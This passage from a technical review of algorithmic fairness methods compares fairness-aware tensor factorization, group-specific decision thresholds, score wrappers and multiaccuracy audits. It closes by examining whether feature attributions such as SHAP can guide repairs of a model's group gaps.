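This is a CP decomposition with the same values in all three dimensions. An algorithm can therefore count triples of words, factorize the resulting tensor and recover each topic's word probabilities. If the documents follow the model, a person can interpret a topic by listing its most probable words. The fairness methods were designed for factors like those of a recommender, which have no such interpretation.

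### Giving group membership its own columns

Zhu, Hu and Caverlee (2018), in *Fairness-Aware Tensor-Based Recommendation*, wanted a recommender to satisfy demographic parity between groups of accounts, in the strong sense that an account's predicted rating is statistically independent of its holder's group. Their method, FATR, assigns group membership to columns of its own and then discards them:

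1. Reserve two of the account columns. One contains 1 for every account in group A and 0 for the rest, and the other does the reverse. Training cannot change these values, but it does fit the matching values for users and topics.
2. Add the penalty (λ/2)‖SᵀA′‖² to the training loss, where S holds the two fixed columns and A′ the learned ones. The penalty is zero when every learned column is orthogonal to both fixed columns.
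3. Train the model, then drop the two reserved factors and predict ratings from the rest.

Training could also reduce the penalty without changing the predictions, by shrinking the account values and enlarging those for users and topics. The loss therefore includes a second penalty on the size of all the values.

The dot product of a learned column and group A's fixed column is the sum of that factor over the accounts in A. Orthogonality makes this sum zero, so the group's average is also zero. Suppose two accounts in A have the values 3 and 1 on some factor, and two in B have 1 and −1, giving averages of 2 and 0. Orthogonality requires something like 1 and −1 in both groups, and the fixed column for A can hold the 2 subtracted from A's values. Dropping that column then removes A's average advantage but keeps the differences within each group.

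This works without anyone understanding the learned factors. The developer creates two columns with a known meaning, and the optimizer moves the group averages into them. An attribute with more than two values needs one fixed column for each value, and several attributes can have fixed columns at once.

### Recommending Twitter accounts

The main test used Twitter data. If a user added an account to a list named after a topic, that counted as recommending the account on that topic, according to the slides for Zhu and colleagues' talk. The data contain 16,867 recommendations by 589 users, covering 252 accounts and 10 topics. Face-analysis software estimated the account holders' ethnicity from their pictures, classifying 126 as white and 126 as non-white. Those classified as white received 11,612 recommendations, and the others received 5,255.

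The researchers trained on 70% of the data and suggested 15 accounts to each user. Precision at 15 is the share of these suggestions that matched the user's recommendations in the test data. The mean rating difference compares the two groups' average predicted ratings. The matrix methods in the table handle each topic as a separate two-way table:

| Method | Precision at 15 | Mean rating difference |
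|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tensor factorization | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Tensor factorization with a penalty on the rating gap | 0.052 | 0.017 |
| FATR (gradient descent) | 0.087 | 0.002 |
| FATR (Newton's method) | 0.079 | 0.003 |
| Ordinary matrix factorization | 0.084 | 0.012 |
| Matrix version of FATR (gradient descent) | 0.089 | 0.004 |

With gradient descent, FATR almost eliminated the difference in average ratings, while correct suggestions per user fell from about 1.4 to 1.3. Penalizing the difference directly was much worse on both measures. When Zhu and colleagues protected gender and three ethnic categories together, the gradient descent version worked less well for gender, while the Newton's method version improved fairness for both attributes.

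The table also suggests that moving from matrices to tensors can make a recommender less fair. Ordinary tensor factorization had more than twice the rating difference of ordinary matrix factorization. It may also have gained little accuracy, because *Fairness-Aware Recommendation of Information Curators* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper on the same data, reports a precision of 0.094 instead of 0.084 for the matrix method.

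FATR's tiny rating difference follows almost directly from the penalty, so it mainly confirms that training satisfied the constraint. If every learned factor averages zero within each group, each group's average predicted rating is also zero for every user and every topic. But a user sees only the 15 accounts with the highest ratings, and a group whose ratings vary more can take most of those places even when the averages are equal. The paper does not report how many suggested accounts came from each group.

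The paper also reports a second measure, which compares the full distributions of ratings and fell from 0.366 to 0.020. This would be better evidence, but the printed formula adds up each group's share of ratings over all intervals. Those shares total 100% for every group, so the formula gives zero for any data, and it is unclear how the reported values were calculated.

### Six accounts that defeat orthogonality

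The theorem behind FATR shows that a factor is related to the protected attribute if it is not orthogonal to the fixed columns. The method needs the converse, that an orthogonal factor is unrelated to the attribute, which is false. *Learning Fair Canonical Polyadical Decompositions Using a Kernel Independence Criterion* (Kim and Gittens, 2021) gives a counterexample with six rows. The factor's values are 1, −1, −1 and 1 for the four members of the first group, and 0 and 0 for the two members of the second. The values in each group sum to zero, so the factor is orthogonal to both fixed columns. But its absolute value is 1 for everyone in the first group and 0 for everyone in the second, so it reveals each person's group.

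The same example produces unequal recommendations. Suppose the six rows are accounts, and a user and a topic both have the value 1 on this factor. The predicted ratings are then 1, −1, −1 and 1 for the first group and 0 and 0 for the second. Both groups have a mean predicted rating of 0, but if the user is shown the two highest-rated accounts, both come from the first group.

Kim and Gittens also compared methods on an artificial tensor with 200 rows, half drawn from a normal distribution and half from a uniform one. They trained a neural network to guess a row's group from its factor values. Increasing the orthogonality penalty made the factorization fit the data less well without making the network's guesses any worse. The comparison may be unfair to FATR, because the version that Kim and Gittens write down has no fixed columns. Without them, the factorization has no place to represent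 the group averages, which could explain the poorer fit. Their six-row example does not depend on this experiment.

### Penalizing every kind of dependence

Kim and Gittens replaced orthogonality with a penalty that can detect non-linear patterns, the kernel Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The calculation starts with two tables of similarities between people:

1. Fill one table with the similarity of each pair of people's factor values, using the same Gaussian kernel as an SVM.
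2. Fill the other with the similarity of each pair's protected attributes, which is high for two people in the same group.
3. Centre each table, so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Multiply the tables cell by cell and take the average of the results.

The average is high if people in the same group tend to have more similar factor values than people in different groups. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the factors and the groups are independent. In the six-row example it is about 0.066, because the two zeros are closer to each other than to 1 or −1. Training adds this average, multiplied by a weight, to the factorization error.

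On the artificial tensor, the neural network could no longer distinguish the groups when the penalty was strong enough. The factorization also became much less accurate, which is unsurprising when the groups' values come from entirely different distributions. Accuracy fell only slightly on survey data about 1,473 Indonesian women, where the protected attribute was whether a woman worked. But that dataset is an ordinary two-way table, and a simpler penalty on linear correlation also worked, so the experiment does not show that real tensors need the kernel version.

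The paper also offers a guarantee for any accept-or-reject rule that someone later applies to the factors. If ρ is the penalty and p is the smallest group's share of the population, each group's acceptance rate should differ from the overall rate by at most ρ/p. Such a guarantee would be useful because it would cover models that nobody has built yet.

The bound fails on the paper's own six-row example. The smaller group makes up a third of the rows, so the bound is 0.066 × 3, or about 20 percentage points. But a rule that accepts everyone whose factor value is 1 or −1 accepts 67% of people overall and nobody in the smaller group, a gap of 67 points. The proof defines ρ as a maximum over functions of unlimited size, but the formula used in training calculates something else. Complete independence still ensures demographic parity, but a small penalty does not limit the gap in the way the paper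 states.

*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) proves a different bound for neural networks. Its method also isolates and discards group information, but it learns which dimensions of the network's internal representation to drop. It drops dimensions whose values vary less within the protected groups than within the classes the network has to predict. Researchers have tried similar removals inside language models that screen job applicants.

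For a network with a linear final layer, the distance between any two groups' average outputs is at most

(√2/p) × B × √(Kd) × √HSIC,

where HSIC is the dependence penalty, B is the largest weight in the final layer, K is the number of classes and d is the number of dimensions kept. The square root makes a small penalty less reassuring than it looks, since reducing it to a hundredth of its value tightens the bound only tenfold. The bound also concerns average outputs, before the network chooses a class, and it uses a linear version of the penalty. In the six-row example, that version is zero and so is the difference between the averages, even though a decision rule can still separate the groups perfectly. FairSplit trains with a Gaussian kernel, which does detect the pattern.

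### When independence asks too much

Full independence requires the groups' predictions to have the same spread and shape as well as the same average. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) argue that this can reduce accuracy for no benefit when the concern is a difference in averages. They penalize only how much the average prediction varies with the protected attribute. To do this for attributes such as age, they train a second model to predict the main model's output from the attribute alone, and update it as the main model changes.

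The factor in the six-row example is fair by their criterion. This criterion may be acceptable for salary recommendations, one of their intended uses, if the aim is to give groups comparable figures on average. It is a poor criterion for a ranked list, where the spread of the ratings determines who reaches the top.

Ahn, Jang and Papalexakis (2025), in *Improving Group Fairness in Tensor Completion via Imbalance Mitigating Entity Augmentation*, argue against requiring independence, because removing a protected attribute that is relevant to the task makes the predictions worse. Their method, STAFF, instead aims for equally accurate predictions across groups. It measures the difference between the groups' average absolute errors. For example, if a model's predictions of exam scores are off by an average of 8 points for disabled students and 5 for other students, the gap is 3 points.

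Other papers have pursued similar aims with two-way tables. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) added several measures of unfairness to the training loss of a recommender and found that none of these additions gave the best results on every measure. When ratings were very sparse, fairness on the training data did not always carry over to new predictions. *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Kassab, George and colleagues, 2024) minimizes the error of whichever group has the highest average error.

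STAFF tries to correct what Ahn and colleagues consider the main cause of unequal errors, which is that the data contain fewer entries for one group. It adds artificial entries in four steps:

1. Factorize the tensor in the usual way to get factor values for each person.
2. Find each person's nearest neighbours, using a score that combines similar factor values with a bonus for belonging to another group.
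3. Create an artificial copy of the person. The copy keeps a sample of the person's real entries and gains new ones in cells that the neighbours have filled in. The model predicts the new values from the average of the person's and the neighbours' factor values.
4. Train a new model on the real and artificial entries together, with a penalty that keeps each person's factor values close to those of their copy.

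If similarity and the bonus have equal weight, a neighbour from the same group with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45, while one from the other group with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.75. Through cross-group neighbours, estimates for people with few entries can use data from the better-documented group. Step 3 takes an average because the person's own factor values may be unreliable and the neighbours may differ from the person. In tests with different weights, both the errors and the gap were smallest when the bonus had some weight.

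Ahn and colleagues tested STAFF on three tensors: Open University exam scores, with disability as the protected attribute; music listening, with gender as the protected attribute; and Chicago crime counts, comparing the north and south of the city. The exam data contain 11,742 scores, only 1,092 of which belong to disabled students. With CP decomposition, STAFF had a mean squared error of 0.0242 and an error gap of 0.0037 on these data. The next-best method, which adds the error gap to the training loss, had an error of 0.0380 and a gap of 0.0082. STAFF's error was therefore 36% lower and its gap 55% lower, although the paper reports 59% for the gap.

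The music results are harder to interpret. The paper reports that STAFF, combined with a neural tensor model, reduced the error by 6% and the gap by 29%, but the values printed beside those percentages show an error 9% higher than the next-best method's and a gap only 9% lower.

Ahn and colleagues report that STAFF had the best trade-off on all three datasets, including when they kept only 10% or 5% of the smaller group's entries. STAFF narrowed the gap by making predictions more accurate for both groups. Its competitors, including the kernel penalty, narrowed the gap by making predictions less accurate for both. The researchers did not test FATR, because the kernel penalty had outperformed it in Kim and Gittens's comparison.

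Equal average absolute errors can hide a bias because they ignore direction. A model that predicts every disabled student's score 5 points too low and every other student's 5 points too high has no error gap. Like equal opportunity, the measure also treats the recorded data as correct. In the Twitter data, white accounts received more than twice as many recommendations as non-white accounts, and a model that predicted both groups' recommendations equally well would reproduce that difference. FATR removes the difference on average. The choice between the two models depends on whether the difference reflects the accounts' expertise or the users' prejudice, which the table of recommendations does not record.

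## A finished model: adjusting its decisions by group

Many organizations buy a model and see only its scores. As *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes, a vendor may retrain on its own schedule, or an online service may return predictions without revealing anything about the model. The organization then can't use in-processing, but it can still give each group its own threshold, as the shifted decision boundary did for AdaBoost. Hardt and colleagues worked out which thresholds minimize loss under equal opportunity or equalized odds, and a later test of 11,000 models found no method of fair training that did better. The organization needs a sample of past cases with scores, groups and outcomes to set the thresholds, but only a new applicant's score and group to apply them.

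### The rates each group can reach

A graph can show each group as a point, with the share of its unqualified members the model accepts on the horizontal axis and the share of its qualified members the model accepts on the vertical axis. Equal opportunity requires the two groups' points to be at the same height, and equalized odds requires them to coincide.

An organization that sees only a model's yes-or-no decisions has four simple policies for each group: accept nobody, accept everybody, follow the model's decisions, or reverse them. Each policy gives a point whose coordinates are the group's false positive and true positive rates. Choosing among the policies at random for each applicant can produce any point in the four-sided region between them, and Hardt and colleagues prove that no other points are possible. An organization that sees scores has more choice, because each threshold gives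 a point, and together these points form the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Picking randomly between two thresholds reaches the points on the straight line between them, which fills in any dents in the curve. Equalized odds is possible at any point that lies in both groups' regions.

Suppose each group has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants. The model accepts 80 qualified and 20 unqualified people in group A, but 50 qualified and 15 unqualified people in group B. If B's threshold is lowered until the model accepts 30 more qualified people, it also accepts 45 more unqualified ones. This achieves equal opportunity but raises the total number of errors by 15. It also violates equalized odds by 40 percentage points, because the model now accepts 60% of the unqualified people in B and 20% of those in A.

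| Rule | A: qualified accepted | A: unqualified accepted | B: qualified accepted | B: unqualified accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 80 | 20 | 50 | 15 | 105 |
| Equal opportunity | 80 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| Equalized odds | 50 | 15 | 50 | 15 | 130 |

If no other thresholds are available, B's region lies entirely inside A's, and the two curves meet only where the model accepts nobody or everybody. Any useful solution to equalized odds therefore has to randomize. The solution with the fewest errors leaves B's decisions unchanged and makes A's worse, by accepting a random 62% of the people in A who pass and 3% of those who fail. As a result, thirty qualified people in A lose their places.

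Jiang and Dobriban choose their mixtures of group thresholds by searching the same regions. Demographic parity and equalized odds are linear in a group's two rates, so they fit into a linear program. Equal precision, meaning that the same share of accepted people are qualified in each group, involves a ratio, but it becomes linear once the common precision is fixed, so the method tries a grid of values for it. On COMPAS and a census income task, the method approximately satisfied all three criteria while changing few of the original decisions.

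### What the thresholds cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each criterion using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided into four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With a single threshold for everyone, the lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. It earned 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. These figures are illustrative, because the data recorded default on any account, which is much more common than default on a particular new loan.

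Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default less well for minority groups, and the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose defaults were hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender loses money when it predicts poorly and can reduce that loss by collecting better data. But poor prediction also harms applicants, such as the qualified people rejected in group A.

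### Why a good score is enough

Group thresholds use only the score and the group, while a model trained to be fair can use every feature. Hardt and colleagues prove that this extra information gives no advantage if the score is the true probability that a person is qualified, given their features and group.

Any fair model that uses all the features can be replaced by an equally fair and accurate rule that uses only score and group. The new rule gives each applicant the decision that the original model would give a randomly chosen person with the same score and group. People with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, so this swap leaves every error rate in each group unchanged.

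Real scores only estimate this probability. Their error, d, is the largest difference between the acceptance rates they produce and those the true probabilities would produce, across all thresholds and all combinations of group and outcome. For a loss between 0 and 1, the best thresholds on the real scores have an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above the best possible. If d is 0.02, the excess is less than 0.06.

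### Eleven thousand models

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether real scores are good enough. Hardt had helped invent the threshold method, and Cruz had led the work on FairGBM, a competing method. They argued that earlier comparisons had put the threshold method at a disadvantage in two ways. Researchers usually set thresholds to make the groups' rates exactly equal, while allowing other methods some difference between groups. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could do better because its underlying model produced better scores.

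Cruz and Hardt addressed the first problem with a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. For the second, they introduced unprocessing, which removes a model's fairness constraint by choosing the group thresholds that make it most accurate. Suppose a fair model is 79% accurate with a gap of 5 points, and an ordinary model is 81% accurate with a gap of 30, so neither is better on both counts. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy only to 80%, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's, and thresholds on the ordinary model should give the better fair decisions.

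The study covered 20 methods. Four were ordinary learners: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The others combined these learners with two ways of altering the training data or with exponentiated gradient, grid search or FairGBM. Each method produced 50 models per dataset, with random settings. Five American Community Survey tasks, each run with four racial groups and again with two, and a smaller survey of medical spending gave 11 scenarios and 11,000 models.

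In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the one most accurate on validation data, ignoring fairness. They then adjusted its thresholds for a range of permitted gaps and compared the results with the original models on test data. The adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within 95% confidence intervals. Once the scores were available, finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds and didn't require the repeated retraining that makes exponentiated gradient and grid search slow.

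Fair training can still be useful. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Two of these models came from a method that removes correlations with race from the features, and the third came from grid search. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods may benefit from using more computation. Even so, the best way to use such a model was to replace its original thresholds.

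After unprocessing, models trained with FairGBM and exponentiated gradient had about the same accuracy and gaps as ordinary models. Fair training had apparently changed the models' cutoffs for acceptance much more than the information in their scores. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It splits in-processing methods into two steps, training for performance alone and then adjusting the predictions for fairness, and finds that the two-step version matches the original almost exactly.

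### Where the result holds

The experiment tested only equalized odds, and only on tables of records. Gradient boosting probably comes close to the true probabilities on such data, but a model of images or text may not. The medical survey had only 49,075 records, and its results were too uncertain to rule out a modest advantage for another method. With two racial groups, ordinary models for employment and change of address already had gaps below one point, so those tasks were of little use for comparing methods. Theorists have constructed cases in which thresholding is not optimal, although none appeared among the 11,000 models.

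Later tests mostly give the same result. *Where to Intervene?* finds that post-processing came closer to perfect fairness and accuracy than in-processing in 79% of 11,088 paired comparisons, all on synthetic records with privacy noise. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tries 10,000 pairs of thresholds on a logistic regression's scores for the Adult dataset, and the best pairs clearly beat an in-processing algorithm. The paper attributes the difference to the algorithm's limitations rather than to the thresholds' use of group membership.

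Combining a fairness constraint in training with post-processing seems to add little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trains a constrained model until its fairness gap falls below a chosen level and then post-processes it. The results generally fall between those of the two methods used separately. A developer who wants to compare several trade-offs can instead train once and calculate new thresholds for each one, as *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) proposes.

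These adjustments can't be applied directly when the organization does not know an applicant's group, but it can estimate the group instead. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), a paper about closed language models, describes a method that estimates the probability of each combination of group and outcome from the input, then uses a linear program to find a decision rule based on those probabilities. Such a rule relies on proxies for group membership, which matters for the argument over treating groups differently.

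### Correcting scores with a small tree

A group threshold treats everyone in a group with the same score alike. A wrapper is a small model that corrects a finished model's scores by different amounts for different people. In the version by Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions*, a probability η becomes

η′ = η^α / (η^α + (1 − η)^α).

This raises the odds to the power α. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. With α = 2 the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. With α = ½ they become 2 to 1, or 0.67, and with α = −1 they become 1 to 4, or 0.2.

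A small decision tree chooses α from the applicant's features. It usually splits first by protected group, so that correcting one group's scores doesn't change another's. It then adds the splits that most reduce a bound on the loss. When the protected attribute is unavailable, a tree that predicts it from other features can replace the first split. People can read the finished tree to see whose scores it changes and how, although the underlying model remains opaque.

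In a made-up hiring example, every applicant has a 70% chance of success, but the model's predictions depend on age and an irrelevant feature. The wrapper cuts the average loss in the worst-off group from 1.09 to 0.62, close to the minimum of 0.61.

Soen and colleagues also prove that modest corrections keep the new probabilities close to the old ones. In their main example, this guarantee covers values of α between 2/3 and 4/3. But a positive α never moves a probability across 0.5, so these corrections change nobody's decision at that threshold. Only a negative α does, and it reverses every decision in that branch of the tree. The guarantee is therefore more useful to an organization that uses the probabilities themselves or a different threshold.

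The main experiment applied the wrapper to a random forest that predicted income in California, and compared people on either side of age 25. The more cautious of two versions of the wrapper had a smaller equal opportunity gap than Hardt and colleagues' method but tended to be less accurate. For demographic parity, the wrapper was about as fair as competing methods but lost considerable accuracy. It also failed in some tests on German Credit, probably because the dataset is small.

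### Finding the groups a model fails

Multiaccuracy requires a model's predictions to be right on average within every group that a simple learner can identify, including groups that nobody has named. For every test c in a chosen class, the average of c(x) × (f(x) − y) must be at most α, where f(x) is the prediction, y is the outcome and α is now a tolerance. A test might equal 1 for young women who rent their homes and 0 for everyone else. If a group makes up 10% of the population and its predictions are 0.2 too high, the average is 0.02. The model would pass with a tolerance of 0.03, so small groups need a stricter one.

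Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turned the definition into a repair procedure that needs only the model's predictions and a small labelled sample:

1. Train a simple model, the auditor, to predict the errors f(x) − y from the features. Do this for everyone, and separately for the people the original model accepted and those it rejected.
2. Choose the auditor that finds the largest error. If its average is within the tolerance, stop.
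3. Lower the scores where the auditor predicts that they are too high, raise them where it predicts that they are too low, and return to step 1.

The main test used a neural network that classified faces as male or female. It was 98.4% accurate on photographs like those in its training data, but not on a more balanced collection. The auditor had 855 labelled images from that collection and no information about skin colour. These are the error rates on 415 other images:

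| Group | Original model | After multiaccuracy | After retraining the last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The largest improvement was a drop from about 35 errors to 11 among about 88 dark-skinned women. Retraining worked better but requires access to the network.

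A second test used photographs that were 79% male. Women's error rate fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, while men's rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. The overall error rate was originally 5.4%. The paper reports that it fell to 4.1%, but the rates for women and men imply that it fell only to 4.9%. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" bound that allows increases like the one for men. Under this bound, an audited group's error can rise to three times its original level plus a small constant, although they consider this very pessimistic.

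They also tried giving the auditor the classifier's own internal representation of each image, instead of one from a separate network trained only to compress and reconstruct faces. On the balanced collection, this made the repair slightly worse. The error for dark-skinned women fell to 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on which of the classifier's last two layers the auditor used, compared with 12.5% using the separate network. The classifier had probably discarded details, such as skin colour, that help to identify the people it misclassifies.

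A multiaccurate model can accept two groups at very different rates, and it can also be wrong about individuals. Suppose half of a group repay their loans, and the model predicts a 0.1 chance of repayment for those who repay and 0.9 for those who default. The average prediction is 0.5, which matches the group's repayment rate, so a test of the group as a whole would miss the error. A calibration check would reveal it, because nobody who scores 0.9 repays. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) proves that multiaccuracy is rather weak alone and much stronger when the model is also calibrated over the whole population. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) explains a stricter criterion, multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every group.

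### Equal scores, different decisions

With group thresholds, a lender can accept one applicant and reject another with the same score. How objectionable this is depends partly on what the scores mean. If a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of repaying in group A and 75% in group B, equal treatment may require a lower threshold for B. But Cruz and Hardt prove that when scores are calibrated within each group, the same threshold minimizes loss for every group. Different thresholds can then mean rejecting people in A who are more likely to repay than some of those accepted in B.

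Zafar and colleagues avoided explicit group thresholds by using the protected attribute only during training. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) reply that such methods also treat the groups differently, but less openly and less accurately. If the other features reveal everyone's group, a flexible model can reproduce group thresholds exactly. If they only partly reveal it, the model has to favour people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

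Their example is a simulated employer that has always hired on experience alone. Men average 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tend to have longer hair. Zafar and colleagues' method nearly equalized the hiring rates by giving weight to hair length. The new model rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the employer would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the employer would have rejected as too inexperienced. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that using such a system could amplify the injustice it was meant to correct.

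Group thresholds avoid this because they accept the highest-scoring people in each group first. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any pair of acceptance rates, this is also the most accurate policy if the scores are the true probabilities. A developer can also require that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place.

The harm was smaller in real admissions data. The researchers took about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science and changed a quarter of the admitted women's outcomes to rejections, to imitate past discrimination. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. In the half of the applications held back for testing, Zafar and colleagues' method turned 43 acceptances into rejections, five of them for women. It raised the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates from 71.4% to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. Group-specific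 thresholds raised the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1%.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The ratios compare the protected group's acceptance rate with everyone else's, and the last column shows what thresholds achieved at the constrained model's accuracy:

| Task (protected attribute) | Ordinary model: accuracy | Ordinary model: ratio | Constrained model: accuracy | Constrained model: ratio | Thresholds: ratio |
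|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 85% | 31% | 85% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing (marital status) | 89% | 82% | 89% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default (sex) | 82% | 88% | 74% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departures (marital status) | 87% | 65% | 86% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departures (marital status) | 80% | 49% | 79% | 84% | 100% |

The table probably exaggerates the advantage of thresholds. On census income data, the constraint made the ratio slightly worse, whereas Zafar and colleagues had moved the ratio towards 100% on their own training data. On credit default data, the constraint lowered both accuracy and the ratio. Lipton and colleagues attribute these results to the method's approximations and base their argument on the proof.

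A better group-blind method would still have to use proxies. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) derives the most accurate classifier that satisfies demographic parity without seeing anyone's group. Its decisions depend on the probability that a person belongs to each group, and it generally does not rank people within a group by their predicted outcomes.

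Lipton and colleagues' reply is therefore strong against anyone who wants both equal acceptance rates and the same decision for equally qualified people, because hiding the protected attribute does not achieve both. It is weaker against someone who rejects equal acceptance rates as a goal or thinks that openly classifying people by race is wrong in itself. Whether the law allows group thresholds is a separate question, which matters most in lending.

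## What explanations must show before they can guide a fairness fix

Giving each group its own threshold leaves an opaque model unchanged. A developer who would rather repair the model needs to know what to change and how the model will behave after the change. The most common explanation methods show how much each feature contributed to a decision, or which change to an applicant's record would have reversed it. These methods describe the current model, so they don't show what a repair would do. So far, explanations seem more useful for checking how a fairness method works than for choosing what to fix.

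### Attribution and counterfactual explanation

Feature attribution divides one prediction among the model's features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single person and uses the simple model's coefficients as the attributions. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

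In SHAP, the players are features, and the winnings are the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction. Start by knowing nothing about the person, then reveal their features one at a time, updating the expected prediction each time. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which revealing it moves the prediction, over every possible order. With p features, the value for feature j is

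φⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p!] × (v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)),

where T runs over every set of features without j, and v(T) is the expected prediction when we know only the features in T. The fraction in brackets is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before j. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually approximates the sum.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times how far the person's value is above or below the average. If a score rises by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income, an applicant who earns $10,000 more than average gets +0.10 for income.

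A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "the bank would have approved this loan if your income had been $3,000 higher".

### Five things a repair needs

Many researchers expect explanations to make models fairer. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types: that explanations promote fairness in general, help people report unfairness, trace its sources and reduce it, inform judgements of fairness, make decisions seem fairer, and let people build in their own idea of fairness.

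Deck and colleagues found many of these claims vague or poorly matched to what explanation methods can do. Counting decisions is enough to check a criterion such as equal opportunity, and a fully transparent model can still be unfair. Explanations can also make a model seem less fair, as they did in one study the survey quotes, where they helped people understand a biased distribution. This is a good outcome if the model really is biased.

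The survey asks researchers to specify which method they mean, which kind of fairness, how the method would bring it about and who would benefit. For a developer who wants to close a gap by changing a model, an explanation would have to supply five things:

1. Where information about group membership enters the model, through proxies as well as the protected attribute.
2. How much of the gap each of these routes causes.
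3. What a particular edit would change, including after retraining.
4. Whether other routes would remain after that edit.
5. Whether the answers hold for the whole population and not only for one person.

A counterfactual explanation of one loan decision might show that the applicant would have been approved with an extra $3,000 of income. It doesn't show whether income is a proxy for group membership, or how many others in the applicant's group just missed the threshold. A developer could calculate the required change for every applicant and compare the groups, but this would mainly show how far each group is from approval.

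### Two proxies and one gap

Attribution does better, but a small example shows its limits. Suppose a lender approved everyone in group A and nobody in group B, two groups of equal size, then trained a model on those decisions without the protected attribute. The model's two features are whether an applicant lives in the north of the city and whether they went to a private school. Each is true of 90% of group A and 10% of group B, and the two are independent within each group.

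A model that approves everyone from the north reproduces 90% of the past decisions, and no rule that uses both features does better. This model accepts 90% of A and 10% of B, a gap of 80 percentage points.

If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, SHAP assigns the address +0.5 for everyone from the north and −0.5 for everyone else, and it always assigns the school zero. The address averages +0.4 in A and −0.4 in B, and the difference between those averages is the whole 80-point gap. These values correctly show how much of the gap each feature causes in the current model, across the whole population.

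Deleting the address and keeping the school, the obvious repair, doesn't reduce the gap. After retraining, the model approves everyone who went to a private school, with the same 90% accuracy and 80-point gap as before. SHAP correctly gave the school a value of zero because the original model ignored it, but a value of zero doesn't show whether a retrained model would use the feature.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that other versions of the Shapley value give different results because they treat the model and the data differently. The usual SHAP calculation fills in unknown features with values from randomly chosen people. Another version uses values from people who share the features already revealed. An applicant with both features then gets 0.34 for the address and 0.16 for the school, because going to a private school raises the chance of living in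 the north from 50% to 82%. This shows that the two features are correlated, but it also attributes influence to the school even though the model ignores it.

A third version retrains the model on every subset of features. Researchers have used it to divide a regression's goodness of fit among its features, but it could also divide the gap between groups. In the example, the gap is zero with no features and 80 points with either feature or both, so each feature gets 40 points. Deleting one feature leaves the gap at 80 points and deleting both removes it, so a feature's 40 points don't measure how much the gap would shrink if that feature were deleted.

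Averaging hides the useful number, which is the 80-point gap of the model trained on the school alone. A developer can find this gap by deleting the address, retraining the model and counting acceptances. With hundreds of weak proxies, there are far too many combinations to delete and test. A constraint on the gap avoids this search because it is measured on acceptances, regardless of which features produced them. It is similarly uncertain whether an edit inside a language model leaves other routes open.

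### When features imply one another

Some features are linked by logic, and then even an exact explanation can mislead. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, give the example of an adoption agency that may prefer parents of the same race as the child but must not discriminate against mixed-race couples. The agency approves a couple in two cases:

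- Both parents are of the same race as the child.
- Neither parent is of the same race as the child, but the parents are of the same race as each other.

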